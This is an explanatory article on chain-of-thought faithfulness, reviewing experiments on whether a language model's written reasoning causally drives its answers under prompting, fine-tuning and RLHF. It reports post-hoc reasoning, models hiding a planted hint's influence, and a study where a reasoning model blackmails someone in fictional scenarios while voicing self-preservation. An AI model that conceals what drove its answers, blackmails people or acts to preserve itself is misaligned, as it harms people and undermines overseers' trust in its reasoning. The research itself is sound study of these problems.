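# How in-context examples, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback change whether written reasoning drives a language model's answer

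## What it means for written reasoning to cause an answer

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. When a question takes several steps to solve, the model can write out the steps before it states an answer, either because the prompt asks for them or because its training favoured text of that kind. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. They often make answers to multi-step problems more accurate, and people read them to find out how the model reached its answer. But the steps don't always cause the answer, because a model can write out a derivation and then state a result it would have stated without it.

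Whether the written steps affect a model's answer may depend on how developers train the model and how users prompt it. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported that worked examples in the prompt strengthened the causal structure behind a model's answers, while two common kinds of further training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, weakened it.

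### The instruction, the steps and the answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each one from the text so far, including its own earlier output. It does this through attention, which *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes as scoring how relevant other tokens are and giving more weight to information from those with higher scores. In the models behind most chat systems, a token can draw on everything before it but nothing after it. When the model reaches its answer, it can therefore use the question, the instruction and every written step, but its design doesn't force it to use any particular one.

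Bao and colleagues split this process into three variables. Z is the instruction: the task description, any worked examples, and the phrasing of the question. X is the chain of thought and Y is the answer. In their example, 625126 + 542611, Z is the instruction to act as a maths teacher and solve the addition problem. X is the digit-by-digit working, starting with 6 + 1 = 7 in the ones place and 2 + 1 = 3 in the tens place. Y is the closing statement that the sum is 1167737. The two numbers stay fixed within each experiment, so changing Z changes only the words around the question.

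*Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) gives the question a symbol of its own. With Q for the question, the process has two stages:

P(X, Y | Z, Q) = P(X | Z, Q) × P(Y | X, Z, Q)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes these particular steps, and the second is the probability that it gives this answer once the steps are written. The second factor is conditioned on the instruction, the question and the steps, because the answer may depend on any of them. Only experiments can show how much it depends on each.

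Real transcripts are messier than the illustration. When GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, worked on the same sum, it used the wrong digits from the third line of its steps onwards. For the hundreds, it added 5 and 6 instead of 1 and 6. Read literally, the steps give 6817137, but the model answered 1163737, which is also wrong but differs from the true sum in only one digit. The model evidently did not copy the answer from its steps, and the digits in the question probably influenced the answer by some other route. Identifying that route would take an experiment that changes something and measures the effect, because a single transcript can't establish it.

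### Four possible structures

A structural causal model is a diagram, backed by equations, that shows which variables cause which. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first directly, while holding the others fixed, would change the second. This kind of change is called an intervention. Two arrows may lead into the answer, the reasoning path (X→Y) and the direct path (Z→Y), and each can be present or absent, which gives four possibilities.

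In a causal chain, Z→X→Y, the instruction (Z) shapes the steps of the chain of thought (X), which determine the answer (Y), and the instruction affects the answer only through those steps. Bao and colleagues treat this as the ideal because psychological studies suggest that people solve complex problems this way. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a training method, defines reasoning as faithful when it follows this chain, so that P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | X).

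In a common cause structure, Z causes both the steps (X) and the answer (Y), and neither of those causes the other. The steps and the answer may still agree repeatedly, as two newspapers do when both print the same agency report. Bao and colleagues describe such a model as explaining instead of reasoning, since it writes steps to suit an answer it already leans towards. This is usually called post-hoc reasoning.

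Full connection has all three arrows. The architecture permits this structure by default, and Bao and colleagues interpret it as a mixture of reasoning and explaining. Under isolation, neither arrow reaches the answer, so the answer comes from the question alone or from chance. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares isolation to reciting a memorised answer.

These structures lead to different results when someone changes the text. Suppose the steps for the sum are correct, and an experimenter changes the tens line to read 2 + 1 = 8 before letting the model finish. If the model built its answer from the steps, it would answer 1167787.

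| Structure | Arrows into the answer | Corrupt a step, keep the instruction | Change the instruction, keep the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | X→Y | Answer follows the error, to 1167787 | Answer stays |
| Common cause | Z→Y | Answer stays at 1167737 | Answer can change |
| Full connection | X→Y and Z→Y | Answer follows the error in some cases | Answer can change |
| Isolation | None | Answer stays at 1167737 | Answer stays |

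To distinguish a causal chain from full connection, or a common cause from isolation, researchers must alter the instruction as well as corrupt a step. For example, they might add a remark that the user believes some other number is correct. They run many such trials and compute an average treatment effect, which is the change in mean accuracy that an intervention produces.

If removing a step from a model's written reasoning doesn't change its answer, the reasoning may still have caused that answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) considers a model with several independent lines of reasoning, each enough to reach the answer. If there are k of them, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of the lines, and the others can still lead to the same answer. A model may also compensate for the missing step.

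The diagrams leave out a good deal, and three simplifications matter for reading the research.

First, X stands for visible text, but the model works with internal numerical states that it computes for each token from both the text and the instruction. These states can carry information from the instruction to the answer even if the words don't express it. *CASE* counts this information as passing through the chain of thought, and relies on changes to the visible text to check whether the words themselves support the answer.

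Second, researchers differ on whether to treat the instruction as a separate variable from the question. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, combine the two into a single variable, the prompt, and look for a shortcut from prompt to answer. A model might add the two numbers internally and ignore both its written steps and the wording of the task. Bao and colleagues' scheme, which holds the question fixed, classifies that model under isolation, while Jia and colleagues' scheme classifies it as taking the shortcut.

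Third, newer reasoning models write a long exploratory passage before the orderly steps that accompany the answer. Fu and colleagues give this passage its own variable, T for thinking. They count an effect of either T or X on the answer as an effect of the chain of thought when they place such a model among the four structures.

### Correct, causal and complete reasoning

People may call a chain of thought good because its steps are correct, because they caused the answer, or because they report everything that caused it. None of these guarantees the others. An example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate them. The task is to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. By Pythagoras's theorem, the hypotenuse is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm.

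If asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12, a model that had memorised the answer, 30, could still write a correct derivation that played no part in producing it. Another model might miscalculate the hypotenuse as 16, add 5, 12 and 16, and answer 33, in which case its answer depends entirely on its faulty reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual chains of thought, similarly tells its judges that a chain with a mistaken step can count as faithful if it truthfully represents a flawed process. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes 16 for the hypotenuse but then adds 13 without comment, so the written 16 plays no part in its correct answer of 30.

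They also cite a case from research on a model's internals. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside features that calculate the sum. Asked how it got the result, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. That method is perfectly correct, but the description left out the lookup. (The model gave this account after the fact, so it is a cousin of the chain of thought and not an instance of one.)

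Written reasoning can cause an answer and still lack the third property, a full report of the causes. Barez and colleagues imagine adding the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle prompt. A model may copy 32 into its last step and conclude 32 cm without mentioning the hint. They count this as a failure of causal dependence because, in their view, the written steps are not the fundamental reasons for the conclusion. In Bao and colleagues' diagrams, though, it could still be a causal chain. Editing the last step might well change the answer, because the hint affected the answer through the text.

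Jia and colleagues give more exact definitions of three requirements for a faithful chain of thought, here with X and Y in place of their letters:

- Sufficiency: H(Y | X) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so somebody who reads the steps has little doubt left about the answer.
- Completeness: I(prompt; Y | X) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, and a value near zero means that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the steps are known.
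- Necessity: Y depends causally on X, so that disturbing the steps changes the answer.

They call the three logically independent. A text can predict the answer perfectly without causing it, as in the memorised derivation. Unlike the other two, necessity can't be established by reading transcripts, because it requires an intervention. "Completeness" is narrower here than in Barez and colleagues' paper, where it means disclosing every critical cause. The chain that ends in 32 would probably pass the mutual information test, because the prompt adds no information about the answer beyond what is in the text, but it would fail the disclosure test.

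Researchers disagree about how much a chain of thought must disclose. Barez and colleagues require it to include the causally important factors, but not a one-to-one record of the internal computation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends a looser standard. It treats an explanation as a compression of the process behind it, which needs only enough detail for an outside observer to reproduce the prediction. A chain could meet that standard and still omit a hint, and the paper would more readily call it incomplete than unfaithful. *State over Tokens* (2025) raises a further worry that the meaning a person finds in the text may not match the role the text plays for the model.

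In most of this work, written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. This requires, among other things, that the steps causally affect the answer. Even when an experiment finds a strong effect, the steps may be incorrect or omit other influences on the answer.

### The methods, in the order a model meets them

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated text about internet gambling law and plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model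 with further training, gave a two-sentence answer. This further training is called post-training, and all its methods change the weights.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with suitable responses and train the model to reproduce each response token by token. The model learns to follow instructions and use a set format, and if the responses contain worked reasoning, it learns to write out reasoning too.

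For reasoning models, **distillation** means supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's responses, including its written reasoning. A small model can learn a long reasoning style this way.

In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, people compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Training then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert notes that this training works on whole responses, whereas supervised fine-tuning works on single tokens.

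**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** also uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but trains the language model on them directly. It needs no separate reward model, and the language model generates no new answers during training. Bao and colleagues' evidence about RLHF comes from a model trained with DPO.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based verifier (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026), such as unit tests for code or exact-match checks (Verma, *What Broke & Why*, 2026). The verifier checks the model's attempt, and the result is the reward.

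Developers do not always follow this order. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained one version of their open model with SFT, DPO and then RLVR, and another with RLVR directly from the base model. They had also included instruction data and reasoning traces in a late stage of base training, so the second version had already been trained on written reasoning before post-training began.

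**In-context learning** happens when someone uses the finished model, though a base model can do it too. The user puts worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues in the same manner with no change to its weights. Türkoğlu notes that early experiments on GPT-3 left open whether such examples teach a new task or help the model recognise one from its training. In Bao and colleagues' diagrams, the examples are part of the instruction, Z. Adding them changes Z, while the training methods change the model that turns Z into steps and an answer.

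## How interventions measure the causal link

To find out which parts of the text affect a model's answer, Bao and colleagues changed one part, held the rest fixed, and counted how many answers were still right. They used six tasks. Two are six-digit addition and three-digit multiplication, and a third, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems. In ProofWriter and FOLIO, the model must decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and LogiQA has multiple-choice questions from verbal reasoning exams. They used 204 questions from FOLIO and 500 or 600 for each of the other tasks.

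### Changing the steps, then the instruction

The model first writes its own steps under a standard instruction. Its accuracy with that instruction and those steps is the control. Two interventions then replace the steps and leave the instruction alone:

- **Correct steps.** The model receives a flawless ("golden") chain of thought and only has to conclude. If the answer depends on the steps, accuracy should rise. Only four of the six tasks come with such solutions.
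- **Corrupted steps.** In the maths tasks, random digits replace the numbers in the model's own steps. In the logic tasks, the last third of the statements become negative. Accuracy should fall if the answer depends on the steps.

Two more interventions change the instruction and leave the steps alone:

- **Paraphrase.** GPT-4 rewrites the instruction for a different role. In place of a maths teacher, the model might have to act as a chef who treats the problem as a recipe, or as a detective piecing together clues.
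- **Planted suggestion.** The instruction gains a remark such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong option or by the true answer with one digit changed.

Bao and colleagues run both instruction tests on the model's own steps and, where they have them, on the correct steps too.

The average treatment effect of an intervention on the steps is

ATE = E(Y | do(X)) − E(Y)

where do(X) means that the experimenter sets the steps by hand, and E(Y) is the accuracy, since each answer scores 1 or 0.

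Some difference would appear by chance, so Bao and colleagues apply McNemar's test, which is designed for comparing the same questions under two conditions. It uses only the questions whose result changed. If b questions went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). An edit with no effect should change about as many answers in each direction, so a lopsided split is evidence of an effect. Bao and colleagues draw an arrow when p is below 0.01, meaning that a split at least this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time if the edit had no effect. In their tables, one significant result is enough for an arrow, even if the other tests of the same arrow are not significant. The presence or absence of each of the two arrows determines which of the four types the model and task belong to.

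### GPT-3.5 on six tasks

The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo without worked examples in the prompt. An asterisk marks a significant change from the control. In this table, the planted suggestion appears alongside the model's own steps.

| Task | Control | Correct steps | Corrupted steps | Planted suggestion | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.764 | 0.228* | Common cause |
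| Multiplication | 0.454 | 0.638* | 0.000* | 0.412 | Full connection |
| GSM8K | 0.742 | 1.000* | 0.018* | 0.746 | Causal chain |
| ProofWriter | 0.520 | 0.777* | 0.427* | 0.503* | Full connection |
| FOLIO | 0.588 | – | 0.495* | 0.563 | Causal chain |
| LogiQA | 0.480 | – | 0.440* | 0.433* | Full connection |

GSM8K and Addition are close to opposites. On the word problems, corrupted steps wiped out nearly every correct answer, and the planted suggestion did nothing. On Addition, corrupted steps cost nine answers in 500, while the suggestion cost more than half of them. Even with flawless working in front of it, the model fell from 0.768 to 0.198 once the instruction contained a wrong sum. A paraphrase of the instruction also hurt, taking the control from 0.782 to 0.532. (GPT-4 had orders to add "interference" when it paraphrased, so this is a rougher test than a change of wording.)

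In multiplication, the suggestion had no significant effect on the model's own steps, but with correct steps it lowered accuracy from 0.642 to 0.488. That drop alone changes the classification from a causal chain to full connection.

GPT-3.5 got 0.674 of the addition problems right when it wrote its steps and answer in the ordinary way, but 0.782 in the control, which held its own unedited steps constant. This difference of 0.108 is larger than five of the significant effects in the table, even though neither the steps nor the instruction had changed.

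### When the steps and the answer disagree

Bao and colleagues gathered a second kind of evidence, without editing the reasoning, by checking whether the steps and the answer were each correct. They called it a consistency error when only one was. For arithmetic, they converted the steps into equations and compared these with the correct ones. For the other tasks, two of them read 200 chains per task and agreed on 96% of the 100 that both had read.

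In 64.8% of the additions, GPT-3.5 wrote wrong steps and then gave the right answer. Its steps and answer were both right in only 2.6%. GPT-4 almost never got a sum wrong, but it wrote wrong steps before a right answer in 74.4% of cases. On GSM8K, neither model made any consistency errors.

A mismatch doesn't always mean that the model ignored its steps. GPT-3.5 wrote correct steps but a wrong answer in 44% of the multiplications. Bao and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 had to multiply 858 by 624. It found the correct partial products, 3432, 17160 and 514800, but added them up to 533392 instead of 535392. That answer almost certainly came from the steps, with an error in the final addition. The error rates match the four causal types only loosely. For GPT-3.5, the rate is 12.5% on both FOLIO (causal chain) and LogiQA (full connection). For GPT-4, it is 17.8% on Multiplication (causal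 chain) and 6% on ProofWriter (full connection).

The tasks with the most mismatches may also depend on the model. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) applied the same kind of check by hand to Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B and found the most in logical reasoning.

In Addition, GPT-3.5 probably reached right answers after wrong steps because it could get the total directly from the digits in the question. When told to answer without writing any steps, it got 96.2% of the same sums right, so the written steps, if anything, hindered it.

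The diagram leaves out the question's own effect on the answer, and the experiments don't measure it because they all hold the question fixed. Changing the digits in the question while leaving the old steps in place could measure it. The label "causal chain" therefore means only that corrupting the steps did some harm and that changing the instruction did no detectable harm. On FOLIO, GPT-3.5 kept 84% of its accuracy after the last third of its statements were negated. Those answers may have come from the question, from the intact part of the chain or from lucky guesses.

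### Effects relative to the starting accuracy

A model that starts at 0.9 and falls to zero has an effect of 0.9, and one that starts at 0.7 and falls to zero has an effect of 0.7, although both lost everything. Fu and colleagues correct for this with a relative treatment effect:

relative treatment effect = treatment effect / largest possible treatment effect

The edits are all harmful, so the largest possible effect is a fall in accuracy to zero, and the drop is therefore divided by the starting accuracy. If accuracy rises instead, the effect is recorded as zero.

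Take DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on multiplication. Its accuracy was 0.990 with its own text and 0.652 after random changes to the steps:

(0.990 − 0.652) / 0.990 = 0.338 / 0.990 ≈ 34.1%

Accuracy was 0.988 after random changes to the exploratory thinking before the steps (a relative effect of 0.2%) and 0.982 after a planted suggestion (0.8%). Only the 34.1% effect is significant, so the inferred causal structure is a chain.

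Dividing the effect by the starting accuracy is unreliable when that accuracy is low. In the 2024 experiments, Llama2-7B-Chat solved one of 500 multiplication problems, and none with corrupted steps. The absolute effect is 0.002, but the relative effect is 100%, based on a single question. Multiple-choice tasks have a different problem, because a model that gets no help from its steps can still guess the right answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy on LogiQA fell from 0.480 to 0.440, which is 8.3% of the way to zero but 17% of the way to 0.25, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

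The correct-steps test can't show an improvement in a model that already makes no mistakes, such as GPT-4 on Addition, where its control accuracy was 1.000. Fu and colleagues also warn that the relative effect allows comparisons between models but not between different kinds of edit, so a 34% effect from random digits can't be compared with a 1% effect from a planted suggestion.

### Significance, and two sets of labels

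Whether an arrow appears depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the effect. On ProofWriter, the planted suggestion reduced GPT-3.5's correct answers by about ten in 600 (0.017), which was significant. On FOLIO it reduced them by five in 204, a larger share (0.025), but the effect was not significant. Even if only five answers had changed, all from right to wrong, five changes would all go the same way by chance one time in 16, which is too often to count as significant. FOLIO therefore counts as a causal chain for GPT-3.5 partly because the dataset is small.

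The significance test can also give a large effect and a small one the same status. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Addition fell from 0.996 to 0.278 when the steps were corrupt, a relative effect of 72.1%, and from 0.996 to 0.978 under a planted suggestion, a relative effect of 1.8%. Both effects are significant, so each produces an arrow and the model is labelled "full connection", despite the difference in size. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their types are not strict. They think every model mixes reasoning and explaining to some extent, because even the insignificant effects are rarely exactly zero.

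The rules for drawing arrows changed between the two papers, and some labels changed with them. Both papers classify the same four older models on the same six tasks, which makes 24 pairs. Seven of them have a different label in 2025:

| Model | Task | Bao and colleagues, 2024 | Fu and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | Causal chain | Isolation |
| GPT-4 | ProofWriter | Full connection | Causal chain |
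| Llama2-70B-Chat | Addition | Full connection | Causal chain |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | ProofWriter | Full connection | Causal chain |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | Multiplication | Full connection | Isolation |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | GSM8K | Full connection | Isolation |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | ProofWriter | Full connection | Common cause |

The models did not change between the two papers, and the accuracies reported for GPT-4 match. But in the later paper, Fu and colleagues dropped the correct steps, both as a test and as a background for the planted suggestion. On GSM8K, correct steps had significantly raised GPT-4's accuracy, from 0.948 to 1.000, while corrupted steps had lowered it by an insignificant 0.016. Without the result for correct steps, no significant effect remains to support a causal link from the steps to GPT-4's answer.

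Neither rule is clearly better. A full worked solution normally contains the result in its last line, so a gain from correct steps may show only that the model can copy. But a model that answers correctly after corrupted steps may have detected the errors and solved the problem again. GPT-4 got 26 of the 500 word problems wrong with its own steps and none wrong with correct ones, so isolation, which Fu and colleagues compare to reciting from memory, seems too strong a conclusion. The 2024 and 2025 papers also differ on whether one effect is significant. The 2024 paper does not mark GPT-3.5's fall on Multiplication under a planted suggestion, from 0.454 to 0.412, as significant. The 2025 paper reports the same fall as a relative effect of 9.3% and marks it as significant.

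### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrases and filler

Bao and colleagues modelled their corrupted steps on earlier work at Anthropic, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In that paper, Lanham, Chen and colleagues studied an RLHF-trained assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question, most three to six sentences long, and devised four tests, each meant to rule out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful.

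- **Truncation.** They cut the chain after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the rest was probably post-hoc.
- **Inserted mistake.** A second model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error. The assistant continues from there and answers.
- **Paraphrase.** A model that can't see the question rewords the opening of the chain, and the assistant continues. If the original wording had carried hidden information, accuracy should drop.
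- **Filler.** Rows of dots replace the chain. If the model only needs the extra computation that comes with more tokens, the dots should help as much as the words.

Replacing the written reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy over answering directly on any task, and paraphrasing the reasoning hardly changed accuracy. Lanham and colleagues concluded that neither the extra computation nor information hidden in the phrasing explained the benefit of a chain of thought.

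The effect of truncation and mistakes was measured by plotting how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original chain remained, and taking the area above the curve. An area of zero means the answer never changed. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the area was 0.44 for truncation and 0.52 for mistakes. On ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, it was 0.02 and 0.07. The model scored 96% on ARC Easy with or without reasoning, so the steps had little to contribute. But answers sometimes depended on the steps even when the steps barely improved accuracy. Reasoning improved LogiQA accuracy by one percentage point, and LogiQA still had the second-largest area on both tests.

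These areas reflect any change of answer, whereas the average treatment effect reflects only changes in accuracy. An edit that moves a model from one wrong answer to another therefore affects Lanham and colleagues' measure but not Bao and colleagues'.

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. A high share suggests post-hoc reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion, so the researchers inferred that larger models often reason less faithfully.

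Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this comparison of answers with and without reasoning on three families of open models. They found a similar pattern in some cases, but also a flaw in the measure. Weak models tend to favour one answer letter. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so its reasoning looks post-hoc even though the model can't do the task. To correct for this, they divided the share of unchanged answers by how often the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. This mostly removed the weakest models' high scores.

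The corrected measure tracked accuracy closely, with R² = 0.74, against 0.025 before the correction. (R² is the proportion of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relation to the other.) A model that can solve a problem with or without written steps will give the same answer both times, so matching answers are not evidence of whether it used the steps it wrote. Bentham and colleagues advise against using the measure to assess faithfulness. Their criticism doesn't apply directly to Bao and colleagues' edits, but a model's habit of picking one letter could make a multiple-choice task look like isolation there too.

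### Letting the model continue after the edit

After editing a reasoning step, an experimenter can keep the later steps fixed or let the model rewrite them. Keeping them fixed measures the edit's direct effect on the answer, while letting the model rewrite them also captures the edit's effect through the later steps.

Lanham and colleagues give an example of the second kind. In a made-up population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%, the share of the whole population that owns at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, which affected the answer through the steps the model wrote next. The model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%.

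A newer, more drastic version of this test, *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026), replaced the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o agent with its opposite and had the agent rewrite the remaining steps. Another model then judged how similar the new final answer was to the original. The two were nearly the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of scientific ones and 20% of mathematical ones. In one case, the replacement step denied that humans cause global warming, but the agent still gave practically its original answer.

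Khanzadeh overstates this result by treating it as proof that the written reasoning does not drive the answer. The agent often corrected the contradiction in a later step by going back to its prior knowledge, so its answer agreed with the written correction. The evidence is also limited, because the paper describes a dataset of 500 queries but bases its overall figure on 30 traces. The gap between factual and mathematical questions is still plausible, and it resembles the gap between ARC Easy and AQuA.

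### Text the model would not have written

A model does not normally produce random digits or sudden negations, so its reaction to them may be weak evidence of how it uses its own text. Bao and colleagues encountered this problem when designing their edits. Negating statements in the first or middle third of a chain had no significant effect, while swapping names or shuffling the steps typically made the model abandon the chain and start afresh. They settled on edits that did disrupt the answer. That is sensible for detecting an influence, but it means the size of the effect partly depends on the search for an edit that works.

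Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how much the origin of inserted text matters. They used fictional scenarios in which a reasoning model can blackmail somebody or expose private information, and inserted sentences that might discourage it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different context. All three kinds had effects close to zero. The researchers then sampled many continuations from the model at the same point and kept those that expressed the target idea. These sentences had much larger effects and eliminated the blackmail for some target ideas. Sentences inserted from elsewhere often had no visible effect on the text that followed. In the blackmail scenario, this happened about a quarter of the time, compared with 11% for sentences sampled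 in place.

So when an artificial edit to the steps has little effect on the answer, that is poor evidence that the steps don't matter, at least in decisions of this kind. A large effect, like the one on GPT-3.5's answers on GSM8K, is stronger evidence that they do.

If a sentence is deleted, the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea no longer appears in the rest of the chain, and only then measure the effect. In the blackmail scenario, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important after a single resampling, but after repeated resampling, sentences that made the plan stood out as more important and declarations about self-preservation had almost no effect.

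They also tested how a planted suggestion affects the steps. They gave a distilled 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and collected 40 chains that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first part of the chain and let the model finish. The more of the chain they pasted in, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint had affected the answer through the reasoning, by shifting many small choices. The planted-suggestion test of Bao and colleagues holds the steps fixed, so it can only detect the suggestion's direct effect on the answer. The suggestion didn't change GPT-3.5's answers on GSM8K in that test, but the model might have written different steps if it had seen the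 suggestion while writing them.

### Checking the measures against something else

Researchers have no independent record of how a model reached an answer, so they cannot check a test's results against a known truth. Lanham and colleagues called this the key limitation of their 2023 work. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) still describes all existing measures as proxies and recommends using several at once.

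Jia and colleagues tested their measures on two models whose order they could predict from separate labels of what the models put into words. All the measures showed a significant difference between the two models. But one measure of necessity, which blocks part of the model's attention and records how far the answer probabilities shift, ranked them in the opposite of the predicted order. A measure can thus detect a difference between models but get its direction wrong, which is a problem for any comparison of training methods.

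*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tests how well various signals separate faithful chains from unfaithful ones, using human judgements of individual chains from FaithCoT-Bench. On its scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Knowing only that the answer was wrong scored 0.696, as good as or better than every purpose-built metric. This works because 69% of the chains that people had marked as unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. The metrics scored between 0.63 and 0.67 among correct answers, and none did detectably better than chance among wrong answers. A language model prompted to act as judge did better in both groups, scoring 0.830 among correct answers and 0.679 among wrong ones.

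The human labels are also open to doubt. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) questions whether people can assess faithfulness at all when they see so little of a model's internal computation. A judge model that reads the same text may agree with people without being any better at identifying what caused the answer. And Angdembay and colleagues tested how well individual chains could be sorted, which is harder than detecting an average difference over several hundred questions.

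## What worked examples in the prompt change

Bao and colleagues repeated their interventions on GPT-3.5-Turbo with two, four and eight randomly chosen worked examples in the prompt to test whether the examples make answers depend more on the written steps.

The table shows the average effects on the six tasks, ignoring sign, so an edit that raises accuracy counts as much as one that lowers it. The column without Addition is a plain mean of the paper's figures for the other five tasks and does not appear in the paper. The published averages instead give extra weight to the four tasks that have correct steps.

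| Examples | Reasoning path | Direct path | Direct path without Addition | Accuracy | Causal chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.208 | 0.122 | 0.037 | 0.572 | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.046 | 0.598 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 0.227 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.580 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.229 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.592 | 2 of 6 |

With two examples, the reasoning path became stronger and the direct path became half as strong. The claim that examples strengthen the causal structure is based on this result. The strength of the reasoning path and accuracy both peaked at two examples, and GPT-3.5 never had more causal chains with examples than the two it had without any.

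### The same experiment, task by task

The fall in the direct path comes from Addition, where the effect dropped from 0.408 to 0.104 with two examples. Across the other five tasks, the direct path became slightly stronger. (For Addition with eight examples, the paper's summary gives 0.093, but its detailed results work out at about 0.038. The published average of 0.065 agrees with the detailed results.)

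The pattern is clearest with the planted suggestion. The next table shows how much the suggestion changed GPT-3.5's accuracy when the model's own reasoning steps were in its context. An asterisk marks a significant change.

| Task | 0 examples | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | −0.554* | −0.112* | +0.008 | +0.058 |
| Multiplication | −0.042 | +0.066* | +0.058* | +0.076* |
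| GSM8K | +0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ProofWriter | −0.017* | −0.107* | −0.075* | −0.190* |
| FOLIO | −0.025 | −0.088* | −0.123* | −0.152* |
| LogiQA | −0.047* | −0.010 | −0.002 | −0.008 |

On Addition, examples protected GPT-3.5 from the suggested wrong sum but made it much worse at adding. Its accuracy without any suggestion fell from 0.782 to 0.638 with two examples and 0.354 with four. With two examples, corrupting the written digits raised accuracy to 0.700, while correct steps lowered it to 0.510. If the examples had made the model add badly by leading it to assemble the total from its written digits, corrupting those digits should have lowered accuracy. Both changes are significant, so they count towards a stronger reasoning path, although a model that reasons from its steps would be expected to show the opposite effects.

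On Multiplication, the wrong suggestion started to help. The suggested number is the true product with one digit changed, so perhaps the model used the other digits to correct its own result. The average includes this as an ordinary direct effect.

In-context examples made GPT-3.5 more vulnerable to the planted suggestion on ProofWriter and FOLIO. With eight examples, the suggestion reduced its correct answers by about a third on ProofWriter and a quarter on FOLIO. Most of the gain in the strength of the reasoning path also came from these two tasks. With two examples, that strength rose from 0.175 to 0.254 on ProofWriter and from 0.093 to 0.265 on FOLIO. So on these tasks the answer came to depend more on both the reasoning steps and the suggestion, and FOLIO changed from a causal chain to full connection. LogiQA changed from full connection to a causal chain with two or eight examples.

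Corrupted steps account for the whole rise in the average reasoning path. With two examples, their mean effect grew from 0.237 to 0.333, while the mean effect of correct steps fell slightly, from 0.178 to 0.170. With eight examples, the effect of correct steps was 0.133. Part of the growth for corrupted steps comes from higher accuracy before the steps were corrupted. On Multiplication, two examples raised that accuracy from 0.454 to 0.634, and corrupted steps reduced it to zero with or without examples, so the drop was larger with them.

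Fu and colleagues later recalculated the results using relative effects, which remove that problem, and counted only drops in accuracy. As examples were added, the reasoning path went from 40.3% to 50.0%, 47.3% and 47.3%, and the direct path from 16.2% to 9.2%, 5.7% and 10.0%. They describe the benefit as limited. Here too, nearly all the gain in the reasoning path comes from ProofWriter (17.9% to 45.6% with two examples) and FOLIO (15.8% to 46.6%). If Addition is left out, the direct path rises from about 5% without examples to 12% with eight.

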